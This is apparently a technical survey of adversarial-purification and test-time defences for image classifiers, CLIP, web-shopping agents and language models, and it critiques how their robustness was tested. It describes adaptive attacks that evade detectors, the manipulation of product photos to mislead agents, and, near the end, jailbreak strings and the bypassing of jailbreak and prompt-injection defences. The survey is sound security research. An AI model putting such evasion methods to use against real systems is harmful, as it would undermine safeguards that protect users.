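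Score-Opt-O scored 74.22% under this attack and 64.96% in the main comparison, which is a reason for doubt because a stronger attack on the same defence should not produce higher accuracy. The small sample, with a margin of error of almost 8 points, could explain much of the difference, and the settings may also have differed. AutoAttack may also be the wrong attack for randomised purifiers. Lee and Kim found DiffPure almost 17 points more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD with averaged gradients. If the same is true here, PGD through the full loop could lower all four figures.

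The stop-gradients may also be a problem. AAOpt's residual model and TARO's image prior both enter the TARO-2-AA algorithm as constants multiplied by the current image. If the attack kept those stop-gradients, the software would have computed the derivative of every update as exactly the identity matrix, and the "full-loop" attack on TARO-2-AA would have used BPDA's gradient. Wesego and Rooshenas write that their protocol preserves gradients through the loop, but they do not say how the attack handled the stop-gradients. TARO-2's large fall suggests that useful gradients reached the attacker. The tiny falls for AAOpt and TARO-2-AA could mean either that the residual model works very well or that it blocked the gradient.

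Averaging gradients over different noise draws can also weaken an attack on a random purifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that these gradients can conflict, so their average doesn't give the attack a useful direction. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Wesego and Rooshenas did not use it in their tests.

### The developers' replies

Wesego and Rooshenas checked whether TARO's score comes from the stop-gradient by removing it and repeating the main test. TARO-2's accuracy fell from 88.27% to 86.51%, and the three other versions they tested lost between 1.0 and 1.4 points. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining several noise levels, not from broken gradients.

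This is evidence that the stop-gradient is not essential to the score in that test. However, removing it changes the purifier as well as the attack, because the purifier now differentiates its own target and so follows a different path. The repeated test also appears to have kept the one-step approximation, in which case most of the loop remained hidden from the attacker in both versions. A better check would remove the stop-gradient only for the attacker and leave the purifier unchanged.

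The low-frequency attack seems to provide stronger support because it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0.0%. *DiffBreak* also showed that the attack defeats diffusion purifiers that take a majority vote over several purified copies, so averaging over 20 purifications does not by itself explain why AAOpt and TARO-2-AA withstood it. The attack ran for 100 steps with 20 draws per step, on 64 images in each of three trials. If the trials used different images, TARO-2-AA classified 173 of 192 images correctly and AAOpt classified 164. The margins of error are 4 and 5 percentage points, respectively, so the test does not show that either is better.

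It does show that an attack that completely defeats DiffPure can have almost no effect on these optimisers. But the attack needs gradients too, and Wesego and Rooshenas do not specify whether it computed them through the full loop or with the one-step approximation. DiffPure has no stop-gradients and no inner gradient for the attack to lose, so the same attack code could be much more effective against DiffPure than against an optimiser.

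Another test avoided the optimisers' gradients altogether by giving them low-frequency examples computed on a version of DiffPure with the same diffusion model. AAOpt scored 93.2% and TARO-2-AA 94.7%, slightly above their clean accuracies in the other tests. Examples that defeat DiffPure therefore have essentially no effect on these methods, which is evidence against a weakness shared by everything built on that diffusion model. The result is weaker evidence about examples designed for the optimisers themselves. A more demanding transfer test would compute the examples on an optimiser such as Score-Opt, whose updates resemble TARO's much more closely.

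### TARO's weakness under ℓ2 attacks

TARO-2 scored 69.21% in the one-step PGD test with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, below AAOpt (86.40%), DiffPure (82.11%) and two adversarially trained networks (85.05% and 86.14%). Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that ℓ2 perturbations are smoother and more spread out, so the coarse denoiser removes less of them.

Their remedy is the optional penalty on disagreement between the two denoised images, which raised TARO-2's accuracy to 88.99%. Adding AAOpt's residual model raised it to 88.19%. The penalty does not seem to require knowing the norm in advance. With the extrapolation strength γ at 1.5, one configuration scored 87.82% under the ℓ∞ attack and 89.05% under the ℓ2 attack, with 92.77% clean accuracy. But both accuracies under attack come from the one-step test, and Wesego and Rooshenas report no full-loop test of the penalised version. The penalty also makes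 the loop harder to differentiate, because it adds a gradient through both denoisers, so the attack must again compute second derivatives.

TARO's original weakness to ℓ2 attacks casts further doubt on its ℓ∞ score. DiffPure, Score-Opt and AAOpt did better under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack, as expected with these budgets. TARO without the penalty or the residual model did worse under the ℓ2 attack, by 19 points with two noise levels and 20 with three. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an average change of only about 2 of the 255 steps per value, so most of the changes should fit within the ℓ∞ limit of 8. An attacker could clip the few larger ones and use the result as an ℓ∞ attack.

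If most of the clipped examples still fooled TARO-2, its ℓ∞ accuracy would be close to 70% even without better gradients, in line with the 71.09% from the full-loop test. The check would need almost no computation because the ℓ2 examples already exist.

### AAOpt's dependence on known attacks

In the full-loop test, the learned residual model raised TARO's score by 16 points, taking it from roughly matching adversarial training to clearly beating it. But the model learned from attacks that the defender generated, so it may help less against other kinds of attack.

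The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. AAOpt's high score under low-frequency perturbations, which look very different from the output of an ordinary PGD attack, suggests that the residual model generalises well, if the attack was sound. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet with larger pictures than CIFAR-10, the model did not help. TARO-2-AA scored 67.3% against TARO-2's 72.3%, and AAOpt scored 66.4% against Score-Opt-O's 69.5%. These results again come from PGD with averaged gradients, which is not described as covering the full loop.

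The residual model also did slightly worse on images with ordinary damage such as snow or compression. Across five kinds of damage, TARO-2 averaged 89.1% and TARO-2-AA 87.4%, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone. This benefit of both purifiers doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, because ordinary damage isn't designed to fool the classifier.

An evaluator could measure the dependence directly by training the residual model only on ℓ∞ attacks and then testing it with ℓ1 attacks, ℓ2 attacks and small geometric distortions, using full gradients throughout.

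### The experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment is a PGD attack on the unmodified purifiers, using exact gradients through the complete purification loop. The attacker would ignore the stop-gradients when differentiating but leave the purifier's updates unchanged. Each update would have to use the same noise when recomputed, as in the checkpointing method that Du and colleagues used on diffusion and energy-based purifiers.

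An exact attack on TARO-2 is computationally feasible. TARO-2 runs its denoiser twice in each of 20 steps, or 40 times per purification, compared with 100 times for DiffPure. The attack that Li and colleagues ran on DiffPure would therefore take 160,000 denoiser runs per image instead of 400,000, before the extra work of the backward pass. It would not need second derivatives of the denoiser, because TARO's update uses the denoiser's output and not its gradient. An exact attack on Score-Opt would need them, because each update in the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published takes the gradient of a loss that contains the denoiser.

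A test on 1,000 images would reduce the margin of error to between 2 and 3 points. The evaluator should use the same configuration of the defence for all attacks, save the highest-loss image, and score it with fresh noise. Doubling the number of steps and draws, as Li and colleagues did for DiffPure, would show whether the attack had converged. Wesego and Rooshenas report no comparable check.

The planted-example test by Zimmermann and colleagues would also work well on AAOpt and TARO if the evaluator fixed the noise, because neither uses the classifier while purifying. If the attack missed the planted examples, a high robust accuracy would not be evidence that the purifier works.

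If TARO-2-AA kept more than 80% accuracy under an attack that had converged and passed that test, it would be well ahead of every static network on the RobustBench list for this budget, and sceptics would have to explain the result. DiffPure lost about 25 points when evaluators replaced approximate gradients with better ones. A smaller loss of 14 points would bring TARO-2-AA level with the leading adversarially trained network, which needs only one pass per image.

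## Vision-language models, screen-reading agents and language models

The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the previous sections can choose only among ten classes. CLIP, the model that CLIPure defends, accepts any list of classes that the user writes down. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million captioned pictures, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each candidate class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the name. CLIP measures the cosine similarity sᵢ between the image's embedding and each caption's embedding, and converts the similarities into probabilities:

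pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/γ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/γ)

The constant γ is about 0.01, so small differences in similarity change the probabilities a lot. If the similarity is 0.28 for "a photo of a cat" and 0.25 for "a photo of a dog", CLIP gives the cat a probability of 95%.

This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training examples of the classes. CLIP is easy to attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, ran ten steps of PGD against a common version of CLIP at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 63.6% to 1.0%. The weakness extends beyond classification, because developers build CLIP's image encoder into larger models that answer questions about pictures.

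Adversarial training is less attractive here than on CIFAR-10. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of CLIP that other teams had fine-tuned on adversarial examples. Across 12 datasets, these versions had clean accuracy between 43% and 54%, compared with 66.5% for the original CLIP, and none kept more than 6% accuracy at an attack budget of 4/255. Fine-tuning on one dataset also tends to make CLIP worse on others. Defenders therefore want a method that leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and acts only at test time.

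### Pushing back against "falsely stable" images

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduced test-time counterattack (TTC) in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, and described it as the first such method designed for CLIP. They noticed that a little random noise moves an attacked image's embedding much less than a clean image's. They called this false stability, and suggested that the attack had trapped the image in a region where all the nearby embeddings are also wrong. With more noise, the attacked image's embedding starts to move a lot.

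TTC uses false stability to determine when to act. In the description below, f is the image encoder and x is the received image.

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to each pixel value and compute the relative drift τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. If τ is below 0.2, start from the noise and take two PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from f(x), changing no pixel value by more than 4/255.
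4. Take a weighted average of the starting noise and the two later perturbations, with about 87% of the weight on the last one. Add it to the image and classify the result.

The counterattack needs no label or second network, because it only has to move the image's embedding away from its current position. It has no information about where the correct embedding lies. Xing and colleagues used only clean images to choose the threshold, and set it so that the counterattack would not be applied to most of them.

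The paper that introduced the hedge defence had reported the opposite pattern, with attacked images more sensitive to small noise than clean ones. Xing and colleagues based their finding on images made with PGD. If the pattern depends on how the attacker made the image, it is a risky basis for deciding which images to correct.

### Tuning the prompt or lowering the energy

Other defences change the captions. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed words around the class name with adjustable vectors, which it tunes for each image without labelled data. It makes several altered copies of the image and adjusts the vectors to lower the entropy of each copy's prediction, making each prediction more decisive. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to the copies that seem reliable.

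ET3, by Mirza, D'Orazio and colleagues (2026), changes the image to lower its energy. On the usual definition, a classifier's energy is −log Σ exp(sᵢ/γ), which is low when the image matches at least one caption well. Its gradient is a sum over the classes, weighted by their current probabilities. If an attack has already given the wrong class a probability of 95%, lowering the energy mostly raises the image's similarity to the wrong caption, much as in the anti-adversary.

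Wang and colleagues re-ran TTC, R-TPT and ET3 with their original settings against standard attacks. The AutoAttack column shows results against the suite's targeted version of APGD, with 50 steps. "Everyday objects" covers six of the 16 datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The last row is Wang and colleagues' own defence.

| Defence | All datasets, PGD, 1/255 | Everyday objects, PGD, 4/255 | Everyday objects, AutoAttack, 4/255 | Time per image |
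|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3 ms |
| TTC | 24.5% | 14.7% | 0.6% | 34 ms |
| ET3 | 19.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 23 ms |
| R-TPT | 51.2% | 36.2% | 28.4% | 176 ms |
| Backdoor as Probe | 52.3% | 57.2% | 35.3% | 31 ms |

The ET3 paper's title calls the defence "provable", but the word does not refer to a certificate of the kind randomised smoothing provides. Attackers defeated ET3 on nearly every image at 4/255, so any guarantee that it classifies attacked images correctly must rest on assumptions that ordinary CLIP does not meet at that budget. The paper measured robustness by attacking ET3 with two versions of APGD, each run for 100 iterations. Its comparison with earlier defences applied ET3 to a version of CLIP that had already been adversarially fine-tuned.

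TTC did almost as badly under AutoAttack. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, also found it fragile under strong attacks, and attributed this partly to its all-or-nothing threshold. Malik and colleagues, however, measured 23.56% accuracy for TTC under AutoAttack at 4/255. They used another version of CLIP and nine datasets, and did not attack images that CLIP already misclassified, so a defence could gain accuracy by correcting some of them. Because two tests of the same defence can differ this much, small gaps in a table of CLIP defences are weak evidence that one is more robust than another.

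### A signal the attacker can control

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provides the most direct test of these methods. It re-evaluates six recent test-time defences for CLIP and finds that all six fail under basic adaptive attacks. It attributes the failures to a shared design. Each defence computes a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. TTC's drift τ is one such measurement.

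The weakness follows from the reason for having the measurement at all. To preserve clean accuracy, the defence has to leave CLIP's answer alone whenever an image looks clean. An attacker therefore needs only an image that CLIP gets wrong and that looks clean by the defender's measure. Against TTC, for example, the attacker could maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · min(τ(x + δ), 0.2)

and average the gradients over several draws of noise. The first term makes CLIP wrong. The second raises the drift until it reaches the threshold, after which TTC adds only random noise. Raising the threshold would catch more of these images, but TTC would then counterattack more clean ones.

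This is the same method that Carlini and Wagner used against detectors in 2017. The paper's attack, CLIP-MAD, manipulates the measurement without computing full gradients through the defence, so it needs little compute. An attacker can also combine it with an existing attack to strengthen that attack. In tests on 13 datasets, CLIP-MAD greatly reduced the robustness of several kinds of test-time defence.

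The argument doesn't prove that every measurement must fail, because an attacker might be unable to fool CLIP and get past the detector within the same small perturbation budget. A defence shown to have this property would be valuable. But CLIP alone is wrong on nearly every attacked image even at 1/255, so the attacker usually has many perturbations to choose from and can discard those the detector catches.

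Defenders keep proposing new measurements. *TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) detects attacked images by padding them, then adapts the model to the images it flags. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the features of attacked images tend to shift in one dominant direction when the defender transforms the image. Both results describe images made by attackers who had no reason to hide these signs.

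Some developers have tested their methods against attackers who know about the defence. *TAPT* (2024), which tunes both visual and textual prompts for each image, reported improvements of 36.6 and 38.0 points under AutoAttack on two versions of CLIP. Its supplement adds two adaptive attacks, one of them designed with knowledge of the defence. *ATAC* reports "nontrivial robustness" against adaptive attacks, a much weaker claim than it makes for standard attacks.

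### ReACT-CLIP and Backdoor as Probe

Malik and colleagues published ReACT-CLIP in August 2026. It measures how far the embedding moves under weak noise (d_low) and under stronger noise (d_high), and computes the relative increase

r = (d_high − d_low) / d_low

A falsely stable image has a small d_low and therefore a large r. If weak noise moves a clean image's embedding by 0.4 and stronger noise moves it by 0.6, r is 0.5. If the embedding of an attacked image moves by 0.2 under weak noise and 0.6 under stronger noise, r is 2.

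ReACT-CLIP first uses r to set the strength of the correction. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.03 + 0.042r to ten copies of the image and averages their embeddings. It then moves the original embedding towards this average by twice the distance between them. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.051 for the clean image and 0.114 for the attacked one.

The defence also uses r to decide whether to correct an image. It adds r to a measure of how much CLIP's predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly rotated, blurred or recoloured, and applies the correction only if the total reaches 0.7. Using the combined score instead of r alone raised the share of clean images left uncorrected from 74.22% to 95.44%, and the share of attacked images caught at 1/255 from 85.15% to 93.24%.

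Robust accuracy over 12 datasets was 58.47% at a budget of 1/255 and 59.83% at 16/255, where no competing test-time defence kept more than 14%. But the attack in the main tests targets undefended CLIP and, as Malik and colleagues state, "does not observe the defensive intervention". They argue that this is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what defences a particular user has added. High accuracy under such transfer attacks is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows about the defence.

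The results also show that the attack is poorly suited to testing this defence. A larger budget should never make an attacker less successful, so accuracy under attack at 16/255 can be no higher than the 58.47% measured at 1/255. But a separate test with 100 PGD steps at 16/255 measured 64.25%, only 0.34 points below clean accuracy. The attack pushed the embedding so far that the defence detected nearly every attacked image and applied a strong correction. An attacker who knew about r would use the extra budget to keep r low.

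Wang and colleagues tested *Backdoor as Probe* (September 2026) more thoroughly. In this method, the defender plants a backdoor in the model to detect adversarial examples. A backdoor, which attackers normally plant, is a hidden change that makes a model respond in a chosen way to a chosen trigger.

Wang and colleagues first compare CLIP's internal activations for 1,000 ImageNet images with those for attacked versions of the same images. They take the average difference and keep the part that lies in directions clean images rarely use. This gives a trigger direction t. They choose a target direction y from an arbitrary caption, such as "a white teapot", and edit one weight matrix W in the sixth layer:

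W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

An activation equal to t now adds exactly y to the output, while an activation at right angles to t adds nothing. The defender measures the size of the output in the direction of y. If it is above a threshold that about 5% of clean calibration images exceed, the defence repairs the image with two gradient steps away from its current embedding and one step towards typical clean activations. The choice of caption barely affects accuracy.

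Wang and colleagues built their adaptive attack by subtracting a penalty, weighted by β, from the attacker's loss whenever the output exceeded the threshold. They report results on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 1/255 and ten PGD steps.

| Weight on avoiding detection (β) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 34.7% |

The attack removed almost a third of the measured robustness. Accuracy rose again at β = 1 because the attacker then put too much effort into avoiding detection and too little into fooling CLIP.

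This is better evidence than ReACT-CLIP's main tests provide, but 27.2% is probably still too high. The attacker's loss has no term for the repair, so the attack doesn't account for what happens to images the defence catches. An attacker could differentiate through the three repair steps or use BPDA to skip them. Counting the defence as failing on an image if the attack succeeded with any of the four weights would also lower the figure, without running more attacks. Ten steps at 1/255 is also a weak attack. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the same defence did much worse on the other ten datasets than on everyday objects. Those datasets cover fine-grained classes, scenes and specialist images, and the defence's averages on them were between 8.2% and 17.4%.

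### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

An online shopping agent reads pages made up largely of other people's pictures, so a seller could alter a product photo to make the agent choose that product by mistake. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this attack on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that anyone can download. Each page is 960 by 540 pixels and shows five product cards. The agent has to pick the product named in the search box, and the attacker may change only the photo on one wrong card.

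The main tests use an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, a quarter of the full range, which leaves visible marks. Lin and colleagues argue that the change can be visible as long as the product stays recognisable. Two human annotators recognised the altered photos at least as accurately as the clean ones. The perturbation also has to survive the resizing and compression that websites apply to pictures, so some attacks apply random versions of these steps during optimisation.

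Purifiers designed for classifiers can reduce an agent's accuracy even without an attack. Diffusion models work at a fixed resolution, often 256 by 256 pixels, and existing pipelines shrink the input to fit. On a test of questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues instead divided the image into overlapping tiles and kept its full resolution, which reduced the loss to 4.0 points when they took a vote over 20 purified copies. At 1.41 seconds per copy, this takes about 28 seconds per image. With an average over four copies, the loss was 10.8 points.

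On the shopping pages, Lin and colleagues compared diffusion purifiers with transformations that take little compute, such as JPEG compression. Their main purifier, DC-4, adds noise and removes it in four steps, with more noise in the regions where the model's attention is highest. DC-4+ adds more noise to the rest of the page. SSNI estimates a suitable noise level for each tile, and DiffCAP adds noise until the image's embedding stabilises.

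Lin and colleagues tested each defence against two attackers. The first knew the agent's model but not the defence. The second, adaptive attacker started from the first attacker's perturbation and ran 60 more iterations through the defence, averaging gradients over two noise draws per iteration and using BPDA to approximate gradients through JPEG compression. It produced two perturbations, one made pixel by pixel and the other from broad, low-frequency changes. The researchers scored each defence on the most damaging of these two and the starting perturbation, with fresh noise.

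| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, attacker unaware of the defence | Accuracy, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| SSNI (20 pages) | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% |
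| DiffCAP (20 pages) | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The transformations that take little compute lost most of their protection, as they had on classifiers. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents in which JPEG cut an attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, and optimising the attack through JPEG raised it back to 53.3%. Diffusion purifiers did much better, though DC-4 still lost 30 points. The margins of error are roughly ±7 to 13 points for the defences tested on 60 pages and up to ±20 points for the two tested on 20 pages.

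DC-4+ was almost level with DC-4 against the unaware attacker but 23 points ahead against the adaptive one, though it lost about two more points of clean accuracy. Its extra noise may have hidden more of the perturbation, or it may only have made the attacker's gradients less accurate. The attack used two draws per iteration, which is very few for a random purifier and a tenth of what Li and colleagues used against DiffPure. DC-4+ runs the diffusion model only four times per tile, so a longer attack with more draws would be practical.

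Lin and colleagues check the adaptive attack in two ways. They continue it to 180 iterations to see whether accuracy keeps falling, and they test whether accuracy ever rises with the attacker's budget, which would indicate gradient masking. They treat the adaptive figures for the diffusion purifiers as upper bounds. Neither check would reveal that two draws are too few, because an attack with noisy gradients can level off early and still get stronger with a larger budget.

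The study also weakens the case for adapting the purifier to each input. Sun and colleagues, who introduced SSNI, found that the best amount of noise varies between images. On the shopping pages, however, a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy as SSNI kept 75.0% accuracy against the unaware attacker, compared with SSNI's 56.7% on the full set of 60 pages. Although the attacker did not know about SSNI's estimator, the estimator classed the low-frequency perturbations as ordinary image content, and SSNI raised the noise level for the altered photo by only about 1%. DC-4's attention mask made no clear difference either. Lin and colleagues conclude that the overall amount of noise provides the protection.

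Cleaning only the unimportant parts of a page can't avoid the loss of accuracy. In one test, purifying just the product photos reduced accuracy as much as purifying everything, because the photos determine the agent's choice. Similarly, an attack confined to the letters in a photograph succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 5% for an attack confined to an equal area without text.

These results cover one decision per page. An agent that visits many pages gives an attacker more chances, but it may also detect a mistake later.

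### Filters, rewriting and longer reasoning

Defenders of language models have tried the same two approaches, detecting attacks and altering the input. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested simple versions of both in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. The attacks they studied add a string of optimised characters to a harmful request to make a chatbot comply. The strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter can detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. For example, a text has a perplexity of 20 if the model gives each successive word-piece a probability of 1 in 20. Jain and colleagues also had another model paraphrase each prompt, which often broke the optimised string but made answers to ordinary prompts worse.

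Jain and colleagues considered an attacker who tried to keep perplexity low, and found that the attacks of the time struggled to do this and still work. Text is harder to optimise than an image because an attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can change a pixel value by 1/255. The team left open whether filters are stronger for text or whether attackers only needed better search methods. A manipulative request in fluent English already has low perplexity, so it passes a perplexity filter without optimisation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with success rates above 90%.

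Longer reasoning is the nearest equivalent in language models to test-time optimisation, since it also uses extra computation on each input. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer. In many of their tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the reasoning got longer, without any adversarial training. The method worked less well where the rules were ambiguous, because longer reasoning doesn't settle whether an unclear rule permits a request. They also found that attackers could target the reasoning by making the model reason less or reason unproductively.

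In a purifier like TARO, the diffusion model works independently of the classifier, whereas a reasoning language model reasons with the same network that the attacker is trying to mislead. The attacker's text also stays in the model's context while it reasons.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) questioned the benefit in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They found similar gains in smaller open models, but only on the assumption that the attacker cannot see the reasoning. When they counted harmful content in the reasoning as a failure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. This can happen because each step is another chance to produce harmful content. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Hiding the reasoning helps only if attackers can't extract it. It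 offers less protection when the model can use tools while it reasons, because a harmful step may become an action before the final answer.
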